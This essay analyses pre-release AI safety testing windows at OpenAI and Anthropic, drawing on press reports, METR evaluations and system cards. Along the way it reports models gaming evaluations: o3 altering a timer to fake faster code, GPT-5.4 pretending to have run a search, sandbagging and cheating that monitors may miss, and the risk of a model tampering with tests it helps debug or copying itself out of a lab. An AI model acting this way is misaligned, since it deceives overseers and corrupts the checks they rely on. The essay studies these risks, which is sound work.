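UK AISI's testing time fell to zero for Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the same model. That was, if anything, longer than METR had 18 months earlier, when it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. UK AISI was still doing pre-release testing, and its spokesperson told ITPro that it had just tested GPT-6 Astra.

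In those ten days, METR based its judgement of Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented this with three evaluations of its own: an open-ended research task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and a set of conceptual arguments. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had run 170 tasks in about the same number of working days.

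### GPT-4 as the baseline

The claim that testing at OpenAI shrank from months to days can be true only if an earlier release was tested for months. The public record offers two candidates, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the size of the drop depends heavily on which one is used as the starting point. The table below compares possible starting points with METR's 15-day window for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last OpenAI release for which METR's dates are public.

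| Starting point | Testing window | Change to 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, outside experts | At most 225 days | Down by at most 93% |
| GPT-4o, outside red-teamers | 64–73 days | Down 77–79% |
| o1-preview, METR | 9 days | Up 67% |
| GPT-5, METR | 28 days | Down 46% |

GPT-4's figure of 225 days is the least certain one here. It assumes that OpenAI began recruiting experts on August 1, 2022 and gave one of them the model that same day. If the experts first had the model at the start of January 2023, the window was 72 days, about the same as GPT-4o's, and testing time fell little or not at all between the two releases.

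The comparison also mixes two series. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o figures cover programmes of many individual testers, while METR's cover a single organisation, so testing time would appear to fall sharply even if neither series had changed.

Neither the red-teaming series nor METR's series is enough on its own to show how testing windows changed. The red-teaming programmes provide only two usable data points. The nearest later equivalent is Microsoft's red team, which put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 for "several weeks", and OpenAI gives no dates for its outside red-teaming campaigns against GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. METR's dated series starts in September 2024, when the window was already down to days. METR also published a report on GPT-4 and Claude on 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release. The length of METR's access to GPT-4 would be the most useful missing number, because it would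 give the series a 2023 baseline from the same tester.

The Financial Times report could still be accurate about schedules inside OpenAI, which outside evaluators' dates would not reveal. But the public testing windows don't independently confirm it. GPT-4's seven months and METR's week on GPT-4.5 are not comparable, because the seven months is based on a recruitment date, while the week is a period of access.

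### How much so few points can support

The two best series can prove little, as a rough calculation shows. METR's five testing periods at OpenAI lasted 6, 7, 15, 22 and 10 days, taking the lower figure for o3. Five different numbers can come in 120 orders, and 14 of those are at least as close to a steady rise as this one. So if the order were random, a pattern this upward would appear about 12% of the time. Using o1-mini's 12 days instead of o1-preview's 6 raises that share to 41%, which leaves hardly any trend.

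UK AISI's series at Anthropic has only four values: five, six, three and zero working days. If the order were random, a decline at least this consistent would appear in 4 of the 24 possible orders, or 17%, and a perfectly steady decline would appear in one. These figures overstate the evidence for a decline because they treat the releases as comparable and ignore those with no published dates.

The record is better evidence of how short the windows are than of whether they are shrinking. Among the windows since September 2024 with known start and release dates, only GPT-5's reached 20 business days. The others ran from 5 to about 11. Short windows were therefore already normal for METR at OpenAI months before the press reported a cut in 2025. No public evidence shows that METR ever had months to test a model there.

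Differences between testers on a single release are also as large as most of the changes over time. For Opus 4.6, UK AISI had three working days, CAISI a week and Apollo 12 calendar days. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days and UK AISI had none. The apparent trend therefore depends on which testing windows are compared. Going from METR's 28 days on GPT-5 to UK AISI's zero on Mythos 5.1 suggests a collapse, while going from METR's week on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its ten business days on Mythos 5.1, which keeps the tester and developer the same, suggests an improvement.

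## The case that shorter testing shows safety losing to release schedules

No one can confirm from public dates that OpenAI cut testing from months to days, so the case rests mostly on what people close to the testing told journalists. They said OpenAI shortened testing to release its models sooner, just as the models were becoming capable enough for testing to matter. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," a person familiar with the testing of o3 told the Financial Times. The same person called the new pace "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

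If a company cuts its testing to keep a launch date, it has shown that it is willing to put the date ahead of testing, and its critics expect it to do the same with a more dangerous model. This argument doesn't depend on a test having missed anything yet.

### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times published its story on 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the story cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" for their evaluations, with fewer resources than before. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) identifies the eight as OpenAI staff or third-party testers. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, summarized the change as a cut from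 months to days.

The "months" refer to GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says GPT-4 was tested for six months. Windows Central says "up to six months", which could be true even if most testers had only a few weeks. Six months before GPT-4's launch was mid-September 2022, shortly after OpenAI began recruiting its outside experts.

The word "days" is also imprecise. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some evaluators got less than a week. METR spent at least 15 days on o3, so that can't be true of every tester, though OpenAI's own staff or other outside groups may well have had less time.

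OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also credited automated tests with saving time, but neither answer included a number of days.

The most damaging detail is that GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing, according to a person who knew how the testing had gone. If that is right, a tester with a few days would probably have missed them, and so might one with the 28 days that METR had for GPT-5. But this is one person's recollection, and the published accounts don't name the capabilities or explain the delay. The capabilities may have been hard to find, or GPT-4 may have been so new that testers spent the first weeks working out what to try, in which case later models would need less time. OpenAI responded in general terms, saying that it had tested its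 models and put safeguards in place against catastrophic risks.

Another charge was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released different models. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Outsiders have little evidence for checking that claim. In one exercise for o3, OpenAI had red-teamers compare several models' answers to image prompts without knowing which model had written which answer. The models included a series of near-final o3 checkpoints. Separate results for each checkpoint might have shown whether they differed, but OpenAI pooled those results in the system card. The blogger thezvi had already complained, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, that the test data OpenAI published for o1 did not describe the model it released.

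This matters more when a model is close to a danger threshold. A few more weeks of training are unlikely to push a model over the threshold if the tested checkpoint scored far below it, but they could if the checkpoint scored just below, even if the final model is "nearly identical".

The last charge concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Testers can fine-tune a model on specialist biology data, for example, to see how much it could help someone who had adapted it for misuse. This requires custom datasets, outside experts and a lot of computing power, so a rushed team might be tempted to skip it. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times reported that the company had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini mentions a biology task that GPT-4o could solve after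 fine-tuning but gives no such result for newer models.

OpenAI answered that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. This defends its choice but does not rebut the charge. Within days, OpenAI also updated its Preparedness Framework. The new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune (2025). "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, though he was happy with the update overall. o3 was the first model OpenAI launched under the new version.

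### GPT-4o and the launch party

Verma and colleagues had reported similar pressure at OpenAI before the Financial Times did, in a July 2024 Washington Post story republished in full by the Sun Journal. Three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to speed through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date for GPT-4o. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process" and complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe.

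A representative of the OpenAI team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the critics' claim that they took a single week. He called the schedule "squeezed" but considered the week long enough to complete the tests. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

The representative also described considerable preparation not counted in the single week of testing. Knowing that time would be tight, he had agreed with senior managers in April that if the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group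 that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

A harsher account appeared that autumn. The Wall Street Journal reported parts of it in September, and *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) confirmed those parts through several of its own sources. According to the article, the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she told them that the date could not move. OpenAI wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference opened on 14 May, and it released GPT-4o on 13 May.

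The two accounts, one giving a single week of testing and the other nine days, may describe the same period. The launch fell on a Monday, and the nine days before it contain one working week with a weekend on either side. Neither account gives dates, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, testing ran until the day before the launch and left almost no time to decide whether to launch.

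The nine days and the 20-hour days both come from a single source. Taken literally, they add up to 180 hours per person, or four and a half ordinary working weeks, so a defender of OpenAI could fairly say the team did far more work than "nine days" suggests. But people that short of sleep make mistakes and have little time to check each other's results, and Kahn and colleagues report that the testing was not fully finished or verified when the model launched.

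The preliminary finding was that GPT-4o was safe to launch. Later, according to the same source, a safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", but the researcher told colleagues it might be "high". OpenAI had said it would not release a model rated "high", so if the result had been confirmed before the launch, it should have stopped the release.

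OpenAI said that a flaw in the later tests caused the higher ratings and that "medium" was correct. Both sides agree that tests run after the launch gave a worse result than the one OpenAI had relied on, and disagree about whether that result was accurate. OpenAI may be right, but it had to resolve the conflicting results while the public was already using the model. More testing time before the launch might have exposed either the risk or the flaw. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, so the same result would no longer count against a release under that policy.

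Kahn and colleagues describe a similar case with o1, which OpenAI launched in a preview version in September 2024. Some unnamed employees thought it too inconsistent and not safe enough. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted it out quickly, largely to impress investors in a funding round, and OpenAI released it despite the objections. The team that refines a model after its main training normally finishes before launch, but it was still working on o1 weeks afterward. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the release on the record and said it showed "rigorous evaluations".

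### METR's complaint about o3

The testers in these stories are anonymous, but METR, an outside evaluator, made a milder version of the complaint under its own name. In its report on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, METR wrote that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. This fits Charnock and colleagues' claim that evaluators usually can't build scaffolds suited to a new model in three weeks or less.

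METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability. METR said this was probably an underestimate, but developers and governments tend to treat such figures as close to a model's limit. This is dangerous because a hurried test makes a model look less capable than it is.

The remark is weaker evidence that testing time was falling, because METR had spent fewer days on o1-preview and GPT-4.5. METR may have had longer with the full version of o1, but no dates for that testing are public. On the available figures, "relatively short" means short for the amount of work.

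METR also found a good deal in that time. In 5 of 24 attempts at one programming task, o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer so that its program seemed faster than it was. Across all tasks, it cheated in roughly 1% of attempts. METR couldn't rule out that o3 was hiding some of its abilities. It saw no sign of this in the model's answers, but the answers might not have shown it. Detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning, according to OpenAI's summary of METR's report. Extra weeks of testing without that access might not have helped much.

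### From a fixed date to a weaker culture

People who see shorter testing as a warning about safety culture argue that labs set launch dates to match a rival's plans or an investor's expectations. When a model is finished late, the lab keeps the date and shortens testing, which leaves too little time to act on the results. After a few such launches, staff conclude that their findings don't affect releases, so they test less carefully, stop raising problems or leave. If this is right, outsiders can detect the problem early by tracking how long labs test their models.

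The evidence is strongest for the first step in the argument, that commercial pressure set the release dates. Several sources say OpenAI timed GPT-4o's launch around Google's conference, and the model did launch one day before it. OpenAI denies this and says only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with the launch date and with the safety team having been told to expect less time for testing. The pressure on o1 reportedly came from a funding round. For o3, the Financial Times' sources described a general need to keep up with competitors, and the published accounts mention no event that fixed the date.

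The delay probably cut into GPT-4o's testing time, but this has not been fully shown. The team had already booked evaluators and was waiting for the model, which suggests that the model came late in the schedule. But nobody has said how long the team originally planned to test, so the number of days lost is unknown. Some staff wanted more than the week they got, but that week can't have been a cut from what these particular tests had taken before, because GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework.

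The accounts conflict most on whether the results came too late to matter. The Safety Advisory Group had little time, the tests were unfinished at launch, and the persuasion result arrived afterwards. But the fallback plan gave the team a way to change what OpenAI released without moving the date, though it would have worked only for a problem that was clear by launch day. Because the preliminary results for GPT-4o were good, OpenAI never had to use the plan. None of these reports describes a case in which a completed test showed a model to be over a danger threshold and OpenAI released it anyway. The closest case is o1, which staff judged unsafe, but Kahn and colleagues don't link that judgement to a particular test result.

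The reports offer only indirect support for the idea that staff learn their work doesn't count. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn and colleagues report that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers left within six months. These departures may have had other causes, since OpenAI had also been through a boardroom crisis and a turn towards commercial products. Stronger evidence that rushed launches had changed behaviour would be that the people who stayed reported fewer problems or ran weaker tests on the next model. The representative of the testing team described a reaction closer to the opposite: "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

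Safety culture may also weaken before testing time shrinks, the reverse of the order in the argument. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, before the GPT-4o launch, later described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. If he is right, the culture had weakened before the best-documented case of shortened testing. Short testing would then still be evidence of a bad culture, but it would come too late to serve as an early warning.

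Nine months after OpenAI promised more time for testing, the Financial Times' sources were complaining that testers had "just days". Yet METR's time with OpenAI's models rose over roughly the same period. Both could be true if OpenAI gave METR more time and its own staff less, but only OpenAI's internal schedules would show whether it did.

### What anonymous sources at one company can show

These sources had good reasons to be anonymous. Those who spoke to Kahn and colleagues feared breaking non-disclosure clauses, and those who spoke to the Post feared retaliation. But readers can't tell which tests the sources worked on or how many of their colleagues would disagree. People who think testing went well seldom contact journalists. Some sources may also have spoken to more than one newspaper, so the counts from the three reports can't simply be added together.

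Repetition has made the evidence look broader than it is. Even dozens of articles about "months to days" would rest on the same eight people. Senators also cited the Post's report in a letter asking OpenAI whether it would give US government agencies its next foundation model to test before release, according to the Office of Senator Schatz. The question was reasonable, but the letter is not further evidence that the tests were rushed.

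The one week of testing for GPT-4o is the best-supported figure in these accounts because OpenAI's testing team confirmed it. The Financial Times' figure of "just days" comes from more people but lacks dates or a list of tests. The claims that GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to appear and that testing involved nine days of 20-hour shifts each rely on one person.

If accurate, the reports show that one leading developer with a written safety policy can let a launch date shorten its testing, but they don't show how often that happens at other companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that the companies are "all in a rush", and the GPT-4o story suggests how a rush might spread. OpenAI reportedly hurried because of Google, which could then hurry in response. These accounts include no source inside Google, Anthropic or xAI saying that the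 rush did spread.

Testing times at other developers add only a little support to this case. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, so short testing windows are not unique to OpenAI. But Charnock and colleagues note that providing longer access takes more of a developer's resources. Anthropic's one-week window could therefore reflect either a race to release or a reluctance to have staff support outside evaluators for a month.

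## The case that shorter testing reflects better tools and smaller steps

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its testing more efficient, The Decoder reported. If so, testers may now do in a week what once took a month, and a shorter testing window need not make a release less safe. Defenders of shorter testing can add that developers now release models every few months and that many are modest improvements on the last one, so testers who know the previous model well have less to find out about the next.

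On this view, testing would get shorter even at a company that never let a launch date influence how long it tested. This could also explain why GPT-4's testing took so long, since GPT-4 was a large jump from earlier models and many of the tests that labs now reuse did not exist yet.

### How automation saves days

Much of the time saved comes from building a test once and using it on every later model. METR's 170 tasks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came from three existing collections. METR had already paid people to attempt many of the tasks to learn how long each one takes a skilled person, and it didn't have to repeat that slow work for the new model.

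Computers can also run many attempts at once. Anthropic averaged Claude Opus 4.6's score on 500 programming problems over 25 trials, or 12,500 attempts in all, according to the model's February 2026 system card. If each attempt took ten minutes, running them one after another would take 87 days. Running 500 at a time would take about four hours.

Other models can mark a model's answers and read its transcripts, the records of what it did on each task. METR's automated monitor for cheating, for example, cut the number of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs that people had to review from 385 to 27. The monitor had caught 95% of the known cases of cheating in a set of runs by earlier models. Without it, staff would have had to read all 385 transcripts or check only a sample.

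Developers can also move testing earlier. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training, including helpful-only versions, and its final assessment included the highest score any snapshot reached. By the time the release candidate was ready, staff already had a record of how the model's dangerous capabilities had developed. Counting only the days between the final checkpoint and the release would miss that work.

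These methods save labour, but neither company says how many days the methods save. Outsiders therefore can't compare the time saved with the fall in testing time that the Financial Times' sources described.

### OpenAI's fast and slow tests

On 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The company said it had built a growing set of automated tests to keep up, and that experts would continue to check that those tests measured the right things.

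OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides capability tests into two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a danger threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators. OpenAI runs the automated tests on every model the framework covers and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for a deep dive. If the scores stay below the preset level, the group may recommend no further action.

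Under this policy, a release with only a few days of testing may be one that passed the automated tests. That is a reasonable way to ration expert time if the automated tests seldom miss a dangerous model. OpenAI says it checks them with "periodic" deep dives but sets no interval. It also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a score just below the warning level is a weak reason to skip the slower tests.

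### Replaying real conversations

The most detailed public test of a faster method comes from OpenAI's own researchers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release.

The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user message. The candidate model then wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model was released, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with it and compared the results with the forecasts.

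The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. A person spending one minute on each would need about 11 years of full-time work. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and OpenAI removed identifying details first. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, but for GPT-5.4 they registered their forecasts and scoring rules with an outside archive before looking at the results.

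OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and actual rates across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three later models. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the typical error was a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

The researchers compared the method with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They also compared it with a baseline in which they assumed each fault would be as common as in the previous model.

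| What the method had to get right | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a fault would become more or less common, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 |
| The same, for changes of any size | 20 of 27 | Challenging Prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Closer estimate of GPT-5.4's rates, disallowed content only | 6 of 9 | Challenging Prompts: 3 of 9 |
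| Closer estimate of GPT-5.4's rates, all faults | 11 of 20 | Previous model's rate: 9 of 20 |
| The same, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | Previous model's rate: 3 of 11 |

The top row is the study's headline result, 92% against 54%. But the researchers could pick out those 13 cases only after release, when they knew which rates had changed. A safety team deciding whether to release a model doesn't know that, so the result of 20 out of 27 is closer to what it could expect. Also, three of the older test's six misses in the top row were for extremist content, where its score stayed at zero and so gave no direction of change.

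The simulation failed its main registered test, which was to predict better than the assumption that nothing would change. If it had no real advantage, a result at least this favourable would occur about two times in three. Williams and colleagues explain that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which made that assumption hard to beat.

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set. Only the March forecasts could have helped OpenAI decide whether to launch, and they were not clearly better than either alternative.

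The largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the live ChatGPT system. Without those differences, the researchers estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method did better with GPT-5.1, where the fault first appeared, because an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release. However, this was the only new fault of its kind in the period studied.

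OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents, which is harder because an agent's next step depends on files and services that may have changed. Researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses, using 120,000 sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one chose wrong only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could draw on the original files and past tool responses, that rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

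Outside evaluators could use a rougher version without OpenAI's private data. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data. Evaluators wouldn't need long access to the model, since they can prepare the conversations in advance.

The study supports the case for better tools mainly for common faults. Once the system exists, OpenAI can cover more situations by spending more on computing instead of having staff write more tests. The replayed conversations are also much harder for a model to recognise as a test. But the method can't measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The dangers that most worry safety teams,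 such as serious help with a biological weapon, may well be that rare. OpenAI calls the method a complement to red-teaming and other targeted tests, so the method offers little reason to shorten them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 system card describes estimates from representative conversations as mainly a check that the model had not become noticeably worse.

### When the next model is a small step

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the clearest example of testers doing less because a model resembled one they had already assessed. In August 2025, METR had concluded that "incremental" development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold, or to AI surviving and spreading without human control. It defined incremental as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or in what the model could access.

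METR therefore had a narrower question to answer in November, when it estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR found that this fit the existing trend. It then projected the trend using aggressive assumptions and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To allow for other projection methods, it set an upper bound of 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either danger.

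This approach can cover more than one release. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 before METR's next listed report on one of its models. METR's forecast covered six months of further development at OpenAI, so most of the time between reports needed no new METR evaluation if the assumptions held. Someone who only counted testing windows would miss this coverage. METR has since gone further, planning in its November 2025 progress report (METR, 2025) to assess whole companies periodically instead of focusing on single models.

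METR's conclusion had several conditions:

- **No break in the trend.** A major algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power would invalidate the forecast.
- **Honest and complete answers from OpenAI.** OpenAI told METR that it had not suppressed the model's relevant capabilities, had not trained it to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve its performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements.
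- **A limited set of dangers.** METR did not assess alignment, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion or other forms of misuse.
- **An expiry date.** The forecast ran for six months.

METR also criticised its own definition of an incremental model as circular. The definition depends on the model's capabilities, so testers have to evaluate the model to learn whether they can skip a fuller evaluation. METR said it would in future define the limit by inputs such as calendar time and computing power. OpenAI's framework has a similar problem. It covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only when their capabilities rise by an unexpectedly large amount, and somebody has to test the models to find that out.

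Small steps can also add up. GPT-5's time horizon, as measured by METR, was about 1.5 times o3's. Five steps of that size would turn o3's hour and a half into more than 11 hours, about what METR's standard method gave for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Each model could pass as a small change from the last while the series crossed a danger threshold. METR's approach guards against this better than comparing each model only with the previous one, because it sets a fixed upper limit and an expiry date. But it works only if testers do a full assessment when that date arrives.

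In the renewed assessment, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much with the treatment of cheating that METR called none of them robust. Discarding the cheating attempts, for example, gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgment on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend. That trend was one of the assumptions a new assessment should have been checking.

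Anthropic instead compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and concluded in the system card that Opus 4.8 does not advance beyond it. Comparing with the strongest model avoids the problem of many small steps adding up to a large one. However, Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, so being no more capable than Mythos Preview doesn't by itself make a model safe for general release. Anthropic also relied on its safeguards when it judged the remaining risk to be low.

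Models with similar abilities may still behave differently. In the OpenAI study, 11 of 20 faults became at least 1.5 times more or less common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39 cases per 100,000 replies. Some of this may reflect changes in how people used ChatGPT or in OpenAI's instructions to the model, since rates also varied a lot during a single model's deployment. But a quick check that the new model is only slightly more capable would not reveal these changes.

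### Tests that cannot be hurried

Trials with human participants are the hardest to shorten. Participants need time to learn and do the task, and laboratory work can't go faster than the cells grow. Developers can't safely replace these trials with quicker tests. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on a set of biology tasks, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful and led to slightly more critical errors. Anthropic needed both kinds of test to judge the risk.

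Adding experts can speed up red-teaming, but only up to a point, because an attacker often has to see how the model responds before working out what to try next. Ten people working for one day may all find the same obvious weaknesses, while one person working for ten days can build on each discovery.

Long tasks also limit how much time parallel testing can save, because a set of tasks run at once still takes at least as long as the slowest one. METR gave versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that METR thought would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all ten attempts, and people had to score the results by hand. A model may finish such work much faster than a person, but time horizons are growing. A fault found late in testing, such as the possible bug in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint, can also mean starting again.

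People also have to read the important transcripts. METR's monitor flagged seven of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for possible sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and reviewers found that all seven were false alarms. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it can also miss real cases. METR looked at only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and hoped to cover all its main tests in future.

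Faster graders would not shorten the part of the delay that has nothing to do with running tests. METR waited for OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for five of the ten days before its preliminary report.

Labs may be relying more on slow testing methods as models improve. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on one of Anthropic's main hacking tests, and Anthropic concluded that its existing tests could no longer track progress in that area. Anthropic had also nearly run out of automated ways to show that the model could not replace a junior researcher, and it relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could replace a junior researcher with current or near-future tools, but some thought it might with sufficiently powerful ones. An experimental setup had more than doubled the model's score on one test.

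### When the automated tests are wrong

Automated scoring works best when a correct answer is easy to check and the model is not trying to cheat. In 2025, METR had an AI agent write code for a small set of real software tasks. The code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review. A lab relying on the automated score alone would have greatly overestimated the agent's usefulness.

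Cheating has made this problem worse. Counting cheating as success would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. That difference hardly mattered to METR's conclusion, but for GPT-5.6 Sol, the question of how to count cheating left METR without a robust figure. In both cases, a more naive automated score would have erred towards caution by making the model look more capable. But a grader that looks for misbehaviour can miss it, which is an error in the dangerous direction.

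The STREAM reporting standard asks developers to describe the model that graded the answers, how it graded them, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that intense time pressure makes errors more likely. Checking takes time even in a mostly automated study. After seeing the GPT-5.4 results, Williams and colleagues found that they had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. They also found a programming mistake in their version of the Challenging Prompts test. Both errors had made their own method look better.

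Anthropic describes a more worrying use of automation in the Opus 4.6 system card. Its staff used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model disposed to hide an ability could, in principle, have altered the tests. Anthropic warns that, with development schedules still compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

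Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The first reason doesn't depend on the tests, but the second may depend partly on software that the model helped repair. There is no sign that Opus 4.6 tampered with anything, but Anthropic's account shows that its staff were short of time even with extensive help from the model.

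## The case that public release is the wrong finishing line

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public, its staff were already using the model to repair the software that tested it. A year earlier, some researchers had begun to argue that outsiders were measuring the wrong period. If a model can do harm inside the company that built it, the most important testing has to happen before employees start using it. A developer could test a model for 28 days before launch, and the testing window would look generous even if staff had started using the model before the testing began.

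METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues this by comparing AI with other products. Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger is to the people who buy them. METR thinks powerful AI is closer to a dangerous pathogen or nuclear technology, which can hurt the public without being sold. Thieves could steal the model, or an employee could misuse it. An AI agent with goals its developer never intended could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers, perhaps while still in training.

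Earlier testing would do little to prevent theft, which calls for better security, since somebody can still steal a model's file after the company stops using the model. The timing of tests matters much more for misuse by staff and for misbehaving agents. METR asked labs to at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It still considered testing before public release necessary, because that can prevent many harms by outside users.

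Three months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gave reasons to expect the gap between internal and public use to grow. The paper defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers in these companies, so a model that can do part of their job may be worth more to the company in-house than if it were sold. Such a model can also help build the next one, which puts the leading company further ahead and gives it a reason to keep its best systems to itself. Some of those systems might never be sold, and a count of days before public release would miss them.

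Stix and colleagues wanted companies to test models for scheming before using them internally, and to give selected staff and government agencies a system card at that stage. They also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be read to include internal use, so some legal duties may already begin before launch.

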